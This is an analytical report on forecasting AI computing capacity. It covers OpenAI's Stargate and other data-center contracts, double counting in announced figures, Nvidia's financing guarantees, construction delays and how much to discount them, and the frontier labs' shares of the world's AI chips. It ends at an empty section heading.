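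Even a take-or-pay contract can sometimes be canceled. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small site that tracks these deals, counts $671.5 billion of signed contracts for Anthropic and classifies about two-thirds of that as non-cancelable. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, it can still end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's total is larger, at $730.4 billion, but each dollar of it is weaker evidence of future computing, because OpenAI has no public filing and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

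A contract also depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Oracle warned in its 2026 annual report that if major customers failed to pay or renew, it could be left with very expensive assets that are hard to rent out again. *甲骨文的AI焦虑* (卜) relays Bloomberg's analysis that the main unnamed customer is OpenAI. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI can probably honor all its contracts only if its revenue grows nearly that fast.

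### From one company to many contracts

Under the January 2025 plan, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was responsible for Stargate's finances and OpenAI for its operations. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX were to provide the initial equity. The partners promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately, but they were still finalizing their "definitive agreements".

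The original announcement gave no figure for power. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had committed in January 2025 to securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. That is reasonably consistent with the $500 billion target, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, at the bottom of Nvidia's estimated range.

By then OpenAI was describing Stargate as its "long-term effort" to build computing capacity with many partners, and no longer as a company with its own investors. It said the financing and partnerships might change. This makes the $500 billion total almost impossible to audit, because nobody has published a rule for which spending counts, though individual sites are easier to track.

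| Site | Partners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Oracle | All eight buildings probably running |
| Abilene expansion | Crusoe, Oracle | OpenAI dropped it in March 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | Construction began in June 2026 |
| New Mexico | Oracle | Under construction |
| Wisconsin | Oracle, Vantage | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | OpenAI signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease in January 2026 |
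| Effingham County, Georgia | Georgia Power | OpenAI has contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of power |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, Nvidia | OpenAI signed an 8-gigawatt lease in August 2026 |

Stargate projects in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea are going ahead, but those in Britain and Norway have faltered, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026).

The Abilene expansion is the best-known case of a dropped plan. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* points out, its rebuttal addressed only the existing campus and the wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement, not the expansion. The companies had never finalized a lease for the extra 600 megawatts,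 so OpenAI could withdraw at little cost. The expansion also would not have had power for about a year, and by then Nvidia's next generation of chips would be on sale.

Three weeks later, Microsoft took the project over. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that Microsoft's two buildings will bring the whole complex to 2.1 gigawatts. That implies about 900 megawatts of new capacity, 50% more than the 600 megawatts OpenAI had turned down. A forecaster who subtracted 600 megawatts from expected American computing capacity when the project was reported canceled would have lowered an estimate that should have gone up.

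The effect on OpenAI's computing capacity is less clear. Its head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had chosen to put the additional capacity in other locations. Newswav's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* reports that a source told Reuters another campus already under construction would supply it. OpenAI lost the capacity unless that campus grew by 600 megawatts beyond what the company had already planned to use, in which case the capacity was only delayed.

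Over the same period, OpenAI came to depend less on Stargate and more on capacity from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other providers, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Leasing spares OpenAI most of the upfront cost, but forecasters then have to track both OpenAI and the provider, since either can fail to deliver.

OpenAI still aims to control its own sites. In July 2026 it pledged $20 billion to a project in Georgia that could cost more than $30 billion, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*. Unlike most headline figures, the $30 billion is probably too low. The 3.2 gigawatts of contracted power would support about 2.5 gigawatts of IT equipment, and at Epoch AI's rates the buildings and utility works alone would cost about $30 billion. The chips would add about $65 billion.

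### Secured and running

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity, almost three years early, and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. It didn't say what counted as secured. The 10 gigawatts is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had running at the end of 2025, which was about 1.9 gigawatts.

The two figures may not cover the same sites. At the end of 2025, Abilene had two working buildings totaling 206 megawatts of IT power, about a tenth of what OpenAI was running. Most of the rest must have come from other data centers, many of them older than Stargate. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle alone had reached 6 gigawatts by September 2026, but that most of that capacity was still in development.

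OpenAI's Ohio lease is for about 8 gigawatts of IT power, although SiliconANGLE's headline on August 17, 2026 was *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The 10 gigawatts is the generation that SB Energy, a data-center and energy developer owned by SoftBank, plans to build for the campus. That is roughly the facility power that 8 gigawatts of IT equipment would need, but counting it as IT power would overstate the computing by a quarter.

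OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest in stages until 2032. It will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available. Development depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. The 20-year lease is a serious obligation once the buildings exist, but until then SB Energy bears most of the risk.

The campus needs new power plants to grow beyond its first 800 megawatts. SB Energy's plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, but only about 2 gigawatts had entered permitting by late summer, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Construction of that first plant should start in early 2027. For models released around 2029, a cautious forecaster would therefore count Ohio as adding roughly the capacity of one more Abilene campus, and treat the other 7 gigawatts as a plan for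 the 2030s.

### The trillion-dollar total

OpenAI's overall spending figure has fallen and then risen again.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Deals with cloud and chip companies |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's target for compute |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's projection for compute |
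| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure, from a private presentation |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | To 2030 | Bernstein's estimate for disclosed contracts |

OpenAI's February target of $600 billion was about 31% below the pace of its original $1.4 trillion plan, assuming even spending. The total fell by 57%, but the period also shrank from eight years to five, and the original plan would have put $875 billion in its first five years. Spending would probably have started below average and risen later, which makes the real cut smaller still. The $856 billion in the July presentation almost matches the original pace, although Stan cautions that adding "infrastructure" may have widened the category.

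Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, presents the July increase as an attempt to gain an edge in the competition for computing. Part of the November 2025 total was for backup capacity, on which OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion in case of unforeseen demand, according to Fortune (2025). Backup capacity could be used for training, used to serve users or left idle, so it is a weaker indicator of training compute than capacity with a planned use.

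Bernstein's estimate is the most useful of the five for judging what is binding, because it starts from contracts. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that the brokerage assumed every identified contract would go to plan. Delays or cancellations would therefore lower the total. Bernstein also noted that costs come due as capacity is delivered, and expected them to peak at $184 billion in 2031. The figure in OpenAI's presentation is $242 billion higher than Bernstein's. The difference may be undisclosed contracts, unsigned contracts, or spending on OpenAI's own sites.

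### How headlines add up to too much

Companies often announce the maximum value of a deal, and readers mistake it for a forecast. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is worth up to $22.4 billion, but Bernstein notes that this is a cap and doesn't guarantee CoreWeave any revenue. AIStockWire's totals include such caps at full value. In its results for the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA listed partnerships with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time, subject to definitive agreements". These partnerships belong near the top of the table of commitments, next to letters of intent.

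A multi-year commitment can also be mistaken for a single year's spending. The $500 billion announced for Stargate in January 2025 was twice the combined 2024 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Spread over four years, it came to $125 billion a year, or half their 2024 total. OpenAI's $138 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud division lasts eight years and averages about $17 billion a year. Its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft has no published timetable, so outsiders can't calculate an annual figure.

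Double counting is harder to spot because each company's statement can be accurate. SB Energy is developing 8 gigawatts in Ohio. OpenAI announced an agreement "to secure" about 8 gigawatts there. On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had "secured" capacity at the site, starting with 4.25 gigawatts. Adding the three figures gives more than 20 gigawatts for an 8-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the New Mexico site and OpenAI as their user, so that site's computing could also be counted in both companies' totals.

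Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, or about 16 gigawatts if Nvidia backs the other 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio. The 12 gigawatts must therefore already include the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. Much of the remainder is probably in data centers that Oracle and other cloud companies count as theirs.

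Dollar commitments also overlap. OpenAI has promised Oracle about $300 billion for computing, and Oracle has signed data-center leases to provide it. By mid-2026, six companies had committed $850 billion to data-center leases that hadn't begun, and Oracle accounted for the largest share. Oracle needs OpenAI's payments to cover many of its leases, so adding its rent to OpenAI's $300 billion would count some of the same money twice. Counting each physical site once avoids this problem.

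### When the supplier finances the customer

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI, one of its largest customers, signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, alongside a framework for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026 they were discussing a $30 billion investment separate from that framework, according to BingX's *OpenAI trims 2030 compute plan to $600B, down from $1.4T*. Counting the $100 billion as money OpenAI already had would have greatly overstated its ability to pay for data centers.

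In August, Nvidia agreed to a guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. It applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses lease payments. SB Energy would then look for a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovered. If the minimum were $20 billion and a new tenant brought in $14 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*, Nvidia's obligations begin only when buildings are ready for service, and OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays.

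Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion. If that figure covered all 8 gigawatts, the same terms for 4.25 gigawatts would come to about $133 billion. The smaller capacity would then explain most of the $145 billion reduction, so the reduction may not mean Nvidia lost confidence.

The companies have also invested in their landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank each put in $500 million in January, according to BriefGlance's *OpenAI & SoftBank Fuel AI Race with $1B Bet on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), and Nvidia added $1.5 billion in August. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) describes the Ohio deal as the latest case of Nvidia financing infrastructure built around its own chips. Critics call this circular because Nvidia's money helps create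 the demand for those chips. Nvidia expects $150–200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts. It denies that the financing is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease and that another tenant could use the site.

Nvidia's point about other tenants is valid for predicting total computing, because a chip works equally well whoever guaranteed the building. The guarantee should also make it easier for SB Energy to borrow, and SB Energy will need that help. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts SB Energy's largest AI commitment at 2,057 times its annual revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle.

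The guarantee is weaker evidence of how much computing OpenAI will have, because it protects the landlord if OpenAI stops using the site. It also links Nvidia's finances to OpenAI's. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia could owe billions on the guarantee just as it lost a major buyer, and other projects that rely on Nvidia's support could suffer. Commitments backed by the same few companies are therefore much less reassuring than the same number of independent ones.

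### Why companies announce early

Early announcements help companies find the suppliers they need. Ten days after announcing Stargate, OpenAI requested proposals for land and power and from design firms. A manufacturer of transformers or turbines has more reason to expand for a 10-gigawatt program than for a single building, so announcing a large program can make it more likely to be built.

Announcements also help to raise capital. Data centers need funding years before they earn revenue, and Nvidia argues that frontier developers are growing faster than their credit records can support. Lenders can lend against a long lease signed by a named tenant, even if the tenant pays nothing until the buildings open.

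Political support is another motive. President Trump announced Stargate himself, the day after his inauguration, and the Ohio campus has since received federal land and a place in a program that coordinates federal permits. Promising many jobs helps to win such support, but it can also provoke opposition. In November 2026, voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if it cancels or delays a project, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Depending on their size, these assurances could make OpenAI's future announcements more expensive to abandon. The company also promised to publish construction plans before work starts, which would give forecasters earlier notice.

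The companies mainly answer charges of exaggeration by saying that they can't get enough computing. "Demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today," an OpenAI spokesman said in November 2025. Ten months later OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Both companies benefit when people believe computing is scarce, but Microsoft's quick takeover at Abilene supports their claim.

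A shortage of computing capacity makes it more likely that someone will use a finished site, but it doesn't make sites easier to finish, because developers are competing for the same chips, power and buildings. Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI deploy OpenAI's own chip, plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of those chips in fiscal 2027 but says the timing depends on land, power and finished buildings. A shortage in 2026 also doesn't show that OpenAI will need 8 gigawatts in Ohio in 2032.

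## How much announced capacity is late, cancelled or never started?

Between February and April 2026, three groups estimated that roughly a third to a half of planned data centers were running late or soon would be. In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that such estimates were badly wrong and that its own forecast for the year had barely changed. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides counted different projects.

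### Three estimates of delay

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the energy research firm Sightline Climate, which tracks 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Early that year, only about 5 gigawatts of this was under construction, and about 11 gigawatts had got no further than an announcement (Sightline Climate, 2026). Data centers of this size typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline expected 30–50% of the 2026 pipeline to slip to 2027 or later (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

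Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, wrote that a 30–50% delay in 2026 "wouldn't be surprising". That range is an extrapolation from 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and developers of another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates.

This range is lower than Sightline's own construction count suggests. If 11 of the 16 gigawatts had no construction in February, and projects that large take at least a year to build, then 69% of the capacity would be late. For only 50% to be late, developers would have to start and finish 3 gigawatts in about ten months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that Sightline thought this possible only with dramatic acceleration. Sightline's count may also have left out work already under way.

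SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, looked for milestones such as cleared land and foundations at American sites due in 2026. It checked the images against permits, company statements and interviews. About 40% of the projects were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, based on a Financial Times report. SynMax's threshold is stricter than Sightline's in one way, because only SynMax counts a project that slips from March to August as late.

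One of SynMax's examples is a 1.4-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. It was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed six cleared plots for its ten buildings, with signs of development on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Oracle and OpenAI both said they were on schedule. Epoch AI's June data lists January 2027 for the first capacity at Shackelford, which is closer to SynMax's estimate.

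The third estimate comes from a white paper by Oxford University's Smith School and Marex, a financial services firm that trades commodities. It puts 35–50% of planned AI data centers behind schedule (Oxford Smith School, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule*, 2026). The school's announcement doesn't specify how late a project has to be to count. Marex funded the research, which is mainly about whether markets for copper and transformers have priced in too much construction. The estimate adds little to the other two.

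### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline's list misses most of the construction that matters. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts in the United States in 2026 and found about 5 under construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, the two largest hyperscalers had more than that under construction at their own sites alone. They also argue that Sightline probably tracks large, publicly announced projects, which gives too much weight to inexperienced developers with grand plans.

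SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the projects counted as late were never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due to open that year. SemiAnalysis found a website with little on it except a contact button, and saw no physical progress in satellite images. APR Energy planned to start the first phase of a 400-megawatt campus in early 2026 but was still looking for developers and customers. Cloudburst, in San Marcos, Texas, is making progress, but some public trackers listed all 1.2 gigawatts for 2026 when the company had promised only 50 megawatts.

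SemiAnalysis places projects like these in 2028 or later, so their delays don't affect its numbers. Over the six months to June, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation (data centers that developers build and rent out).

Sightline partly agrees. Wang told Latitude Media that delays are most pronounced among smaller and newer companies.

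The reply also has weaknesses. Sightline's 5 gigawatts covers only capacity due in 2026, but SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether its larger figure includes buildings due later. A forecast that stays the same for six months can still be wrong. And SemiAnalysis sells its forecast, so it has a commercial reason to disparage cheaper ones.

SemiAnalysis documents serious delays at projects that have funding and customers. In New Jersey, a developer new to the American market promised the cloud company Nebius 50 megawatts in four months and 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. In mid-December, about 25 megawatts was running. The first 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast.

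### What 2026 delivered

Nobody has published a full count for 2026 yet, but the largest sites allow a partial test. Six sites (Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus, and Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses) added about 3.3 gigawatts of IT power between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026, according to the latest figures in Epoch AI's directory and site pages. That is more than 4 gigawatts of facility power. The gigawatt Microsoft added in the second quarter also suggests a much faster pace than Sightline's count of 5 gigawatts for the whole world.

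This supports SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline undercounted construction. Some of these sites may not have been in Sightline's sample, which starts with projects announced in 2024. Crews were already clearing land for both Fairwater campuses in 2023.

The 16 gigawatts in Sightline's list may not all have arrived on time, and some rented capacity clearly didn't. When Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance in October, its finance chief blamed late deliveries by other companies. Hyperscalers seem to have done better with their own buildings than with capacity they were waiting to rent.

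Construction also hasn't started on a great deal of announced capacity. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States*, which uses permits and satellite images, counted 574 buildings under construction in November 2026 and 2,613 only planned. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 90% of the 583 projects in the research firm GlobalData's list for 2025 hadn't reached construction by June 2026. Some delay is expected, because permitting, powering and building a large data center takes two to three years or more. The 149 projects from 2023 that still hadn't begun are more worrying.

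### Five forecasts, one year later

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when each of five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. All five were already under construction, so the forecast errors can't be due to speculative projects.

| Site | Forecast | Date reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 | 2–4 months |
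| Fayetteville, or Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not on current plans | No date |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Projected for January–July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | About 4 months |

These dates could be off by a month or more. The range for Prometheus is wide because the site needs about 830 megawatts of IT power to reach the threshold at an overhead of 1.2, but only about 715 at 1.4.

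The three sites that reached 1 gigawatt were about three months late on average. Including Prometheus at its projected date raises the average to between four and six months. Fayetteville is excluded because it has no projected date for reaching 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's four buildings have had 636 megawatts of IT power since June, or roughly 760 megawatts of facility power, and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether they are for Microsoft.

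The five sites' combined capacity was closer to the forecast than their individual dates suggest. By the end of July, when each should have had at least 1 gigawatt, they had about 4.2 gigawatts in total, a shortfall of at least 16%. They passed 5 gigawatts around the start of November, three to four months late. Colossus 2 made up for some of the shortfall at the other sites. Epoch AI had also forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and by late November it had an estimated 1.475 million.

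These figures are estimates, and trackers disagree. Cleanview's November ranking of the ten largest operating campuses, all with at least 558 megawatts, doesn't include Abilene, even though Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered 618 megawatts there.

Meta's Prometheus site shows how an observer can count capacity too early. Meta housed many of the site's chips in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. In June, Epoch AI's data listed the site at 760,000 H100e at the end of May and ranked it as the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* has since cut the estimate for that period to 419,000. A satellite photograph of a completed roof would not have shown whether the tent was operating, but infrared drone video from August 31 showed hot roof vents on only four of the six southern tents. The power plant beside them was running at about 69% of its capacity. The northern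 tents looked finished but were still waiting for power.

Forecasts about two years ahead have slipped further than near-term ones. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and it opened in April. But the expected completion of the full site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, after Microsoft replaced the design of the later phase with a nine-building plan. The date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has slipped from January 2028 to the end of that year. Three of its buildings were already complete in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, but the gas plants that will power them aren't due until the end of 2028.

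### Cancelled, moved or taken over

In early 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its data-center leases. A forecaster could reasonably have taken this as a sign that Microsoft needed less computing than it had planned.

Microsoft's capital spending then rose by more than half in 2025, and its leases that had not yet begun more than tripled in the year to June 2026. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that in November 2025 a Microsoft manager described the dropped leases as "shifting" in capacity planning, and that the company said it had more demand than it could meet. Microsoft had an interest in giving that explanation, but its later spending supports it. Lowering a forecast of Microsoft's total computing because of the dropped leases would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

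When a company cancels a lease, the building may still open with another tenant, as will probably happen with the Abilene expansion that OpenAI turned down and Microsoft took over. Total computing capacity then stays about the same, but some of it shifts from one company to another.

Other projects move to a new site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers often withdraw a proposal before a local vote they expect to lose, then refile it where they expect less opposition. Large companies hold land in several locations for this reason. Moving a project can delay its capacity by a year or more, though the capacity isn't lost. Abilene and New Carlisle both took 16 months to go from land clearing to their first working buildings, and a new site may need permits and power before land clearing starts.

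Cancelled projects are the hardest to count because developers rarely announce cancellations. Sightline had found only nine by February 2026, which would be about 1% of a database of 777 projects. But Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project has been cancelled, so the true number is probably much higher.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 American projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a research firm that follows local opposition. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months.

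The dollar figure is hard to convert into computing capacity. It represents about 3.4 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's rates if it covers finished data centers with their chips, or about 11 gigawatts if it covers only land, buildings and utility works. The count also combines delays with cancellations, and some projects had other problems. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus after community protests, but blamed changes to the zoning rules.

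By June 2026, about a dozen states had introduced bills to temporarily ban new data centers. New York passed legislation for a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, while bills in Maine and Oklahoma failed. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that many of these measures cover places where almost nobody was building. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its governor vetoed a statewide ban, and the four Indiana counties they list as having temporary bans had no data centers. New York's pause came after their count of state bills, and voters approved dozens more local restrictions in November, so the effect on sites due in 2028 and beyond could be larger.

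So far, opposition hasn't reduced the number of proposals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described that level as historic.

Opposition can still seriously delay a well-financed project, particularly one with other weaknesses. Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI was to run on two gas plants. The developer requested permits that would limit each plant to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

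In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use cleaner fuel cells, but these need gas from an unbuilt pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029.

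In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still projected that the site would be complete in 2028, with 1,750 megawatts of IT power. If SemiAnalysis is right, a forecaster using that date would count the site's full capacity too early.

### How much to discount

The evidence supports discounting announced capacity by very different amounts for different kinds of project. The rates below are rough judgments of how much of the capacity promised for a date one year ahead will not be ready by then.

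| Kind of site | Share to subtract | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction for a hyperscaler or frontier developer | 20% | 10–35% |
| Announced by an established developer, with little or no construction | 50% | 30–80% |
| Speculative, with no customer and no secured power or permits | 95% | 80–100% |

The 20% rate comes mainly from Epoch AI's forecasts for five sites, which were at least 16% too high in total by the end of July. A delay of three and a half months would produce a similar shortfall, leaving capacity about 22% below plan on any given date if it doubles every ten months, as the record for power at a single site has done. But five sites are a small sample, and Meta and Microsoft each fell well short at one of them.

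Between a quarter and 40% of projects ran late in 2025 and 2026, which is the best starting point for estimating delays at announced sites. Those samples include nearly finished buildings, so sites with little construction should be late more often. Shackelford might have one building out of ten by its deadline. Even QTS, the experienced developer that built Microsoft's Fayetteville site, was late with about a quarter of the nearly 5 gigawatts it had announced since January 2024, according to Latitude Media. The range of outcomes is wide because an established developer can occasionally move much faster, especially in an existing building.

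Almost no speculative capacity will arrive on time, but some will arrive eventually. GlobalData rates 31 of the 526 unstarted projects from 2025 as highly likely to reach construction, 387 as moderately likely and 108 as unlikely. Suppose 90% of the top group and 5% of the bottom group go ahead. If 10% of the middle group also goes ahead, the total will be about 14% of all the projects. If 50% does, it will be about 43%. At AEP Ohio, 19% of the original interest became contracts, which is within that range. GlobalData's list also includes projects from established companies, so purely speculative projects should be less likely to go ahead than the average project on the list.

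SemiAnalysis treats a project as past the riskiest stage once it has at least two of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. Orders for transformers and other equipment with long delivery times are further evidence.

Most of the missing capacity at sites under construction is late, not cancelled. A forecaster can therefore delay this capacity instead of removing it, moving opening dates back by three or four months for projects due within a year and by eight to eleven months for those due in about two years. Cutting the capacity by a percentage as well would count the same slippage twice.

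The mix of projects largely determines the overall discount. If a list of 10 gigawatts due next year had 5 under construction, 3 announced by established developers and 2 speculative, 5.6 gigawatts would arrive on time at the central rates. That is a shortfall of 44%, well within Sightline's range. If 9 gigawatts were under construction and established developers had announced the other, the shortfall would be 23%.

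## How much new computing capacity goes to training frontier models?

AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's final training runs probably used around half a percent of that capacity. The rest served other companies, ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's own experiments. Even a data center that opens on time therefore adds much less training compute than its total capacity.

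The half-percent figure comes from multiplying three shares: OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing, the share of its computing that goes to research instead of inference, and the share of its research computing that goes to final training runs.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table gives Epoch AI's later estimates for each developer and each developer's share of the 16 million total.

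| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

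The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total of about 16 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but the world total is uncertain because it assumes that chips start working one quarter after they are sold. A two-quarter delay would lower it to about 12 million. That alone would raise the developers' share to 51%, but Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips, so the share would be about 47%.

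The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate. The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger error here because OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small.

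The Google estimate takes more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning computing served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly by running Gemini for business customers, and 57% of the other half:

> DeepMind's share of Google's computing = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

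At Meta, the frontier lab competes for chips with recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half of the chips, with a range from a third to four-fifths. The estimate is based partly on off-hand remarks on a podcast.

That leaves about 10 million H100e outside the five labs. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but the likely uses include recommender systems, smaller developers' language models, and companies' use of models that anyone can download. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also need AI chips. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI's total probably leaves out, and these could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's capacity.

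The leading developers' share of computing capacity has been rising. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which two developers start with 20% of the total and keep growing at OpenAI's pace. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. A forecast that held their share constant would at first underestimate their growth. Later, they would have few chips left to take from other users and could grow only about as fast as the whole industry, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would be too high.

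Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2025 its cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's. If its spending in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches that of the third, it will spend about $29 billion that year, or 58% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending.

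### Research and inference

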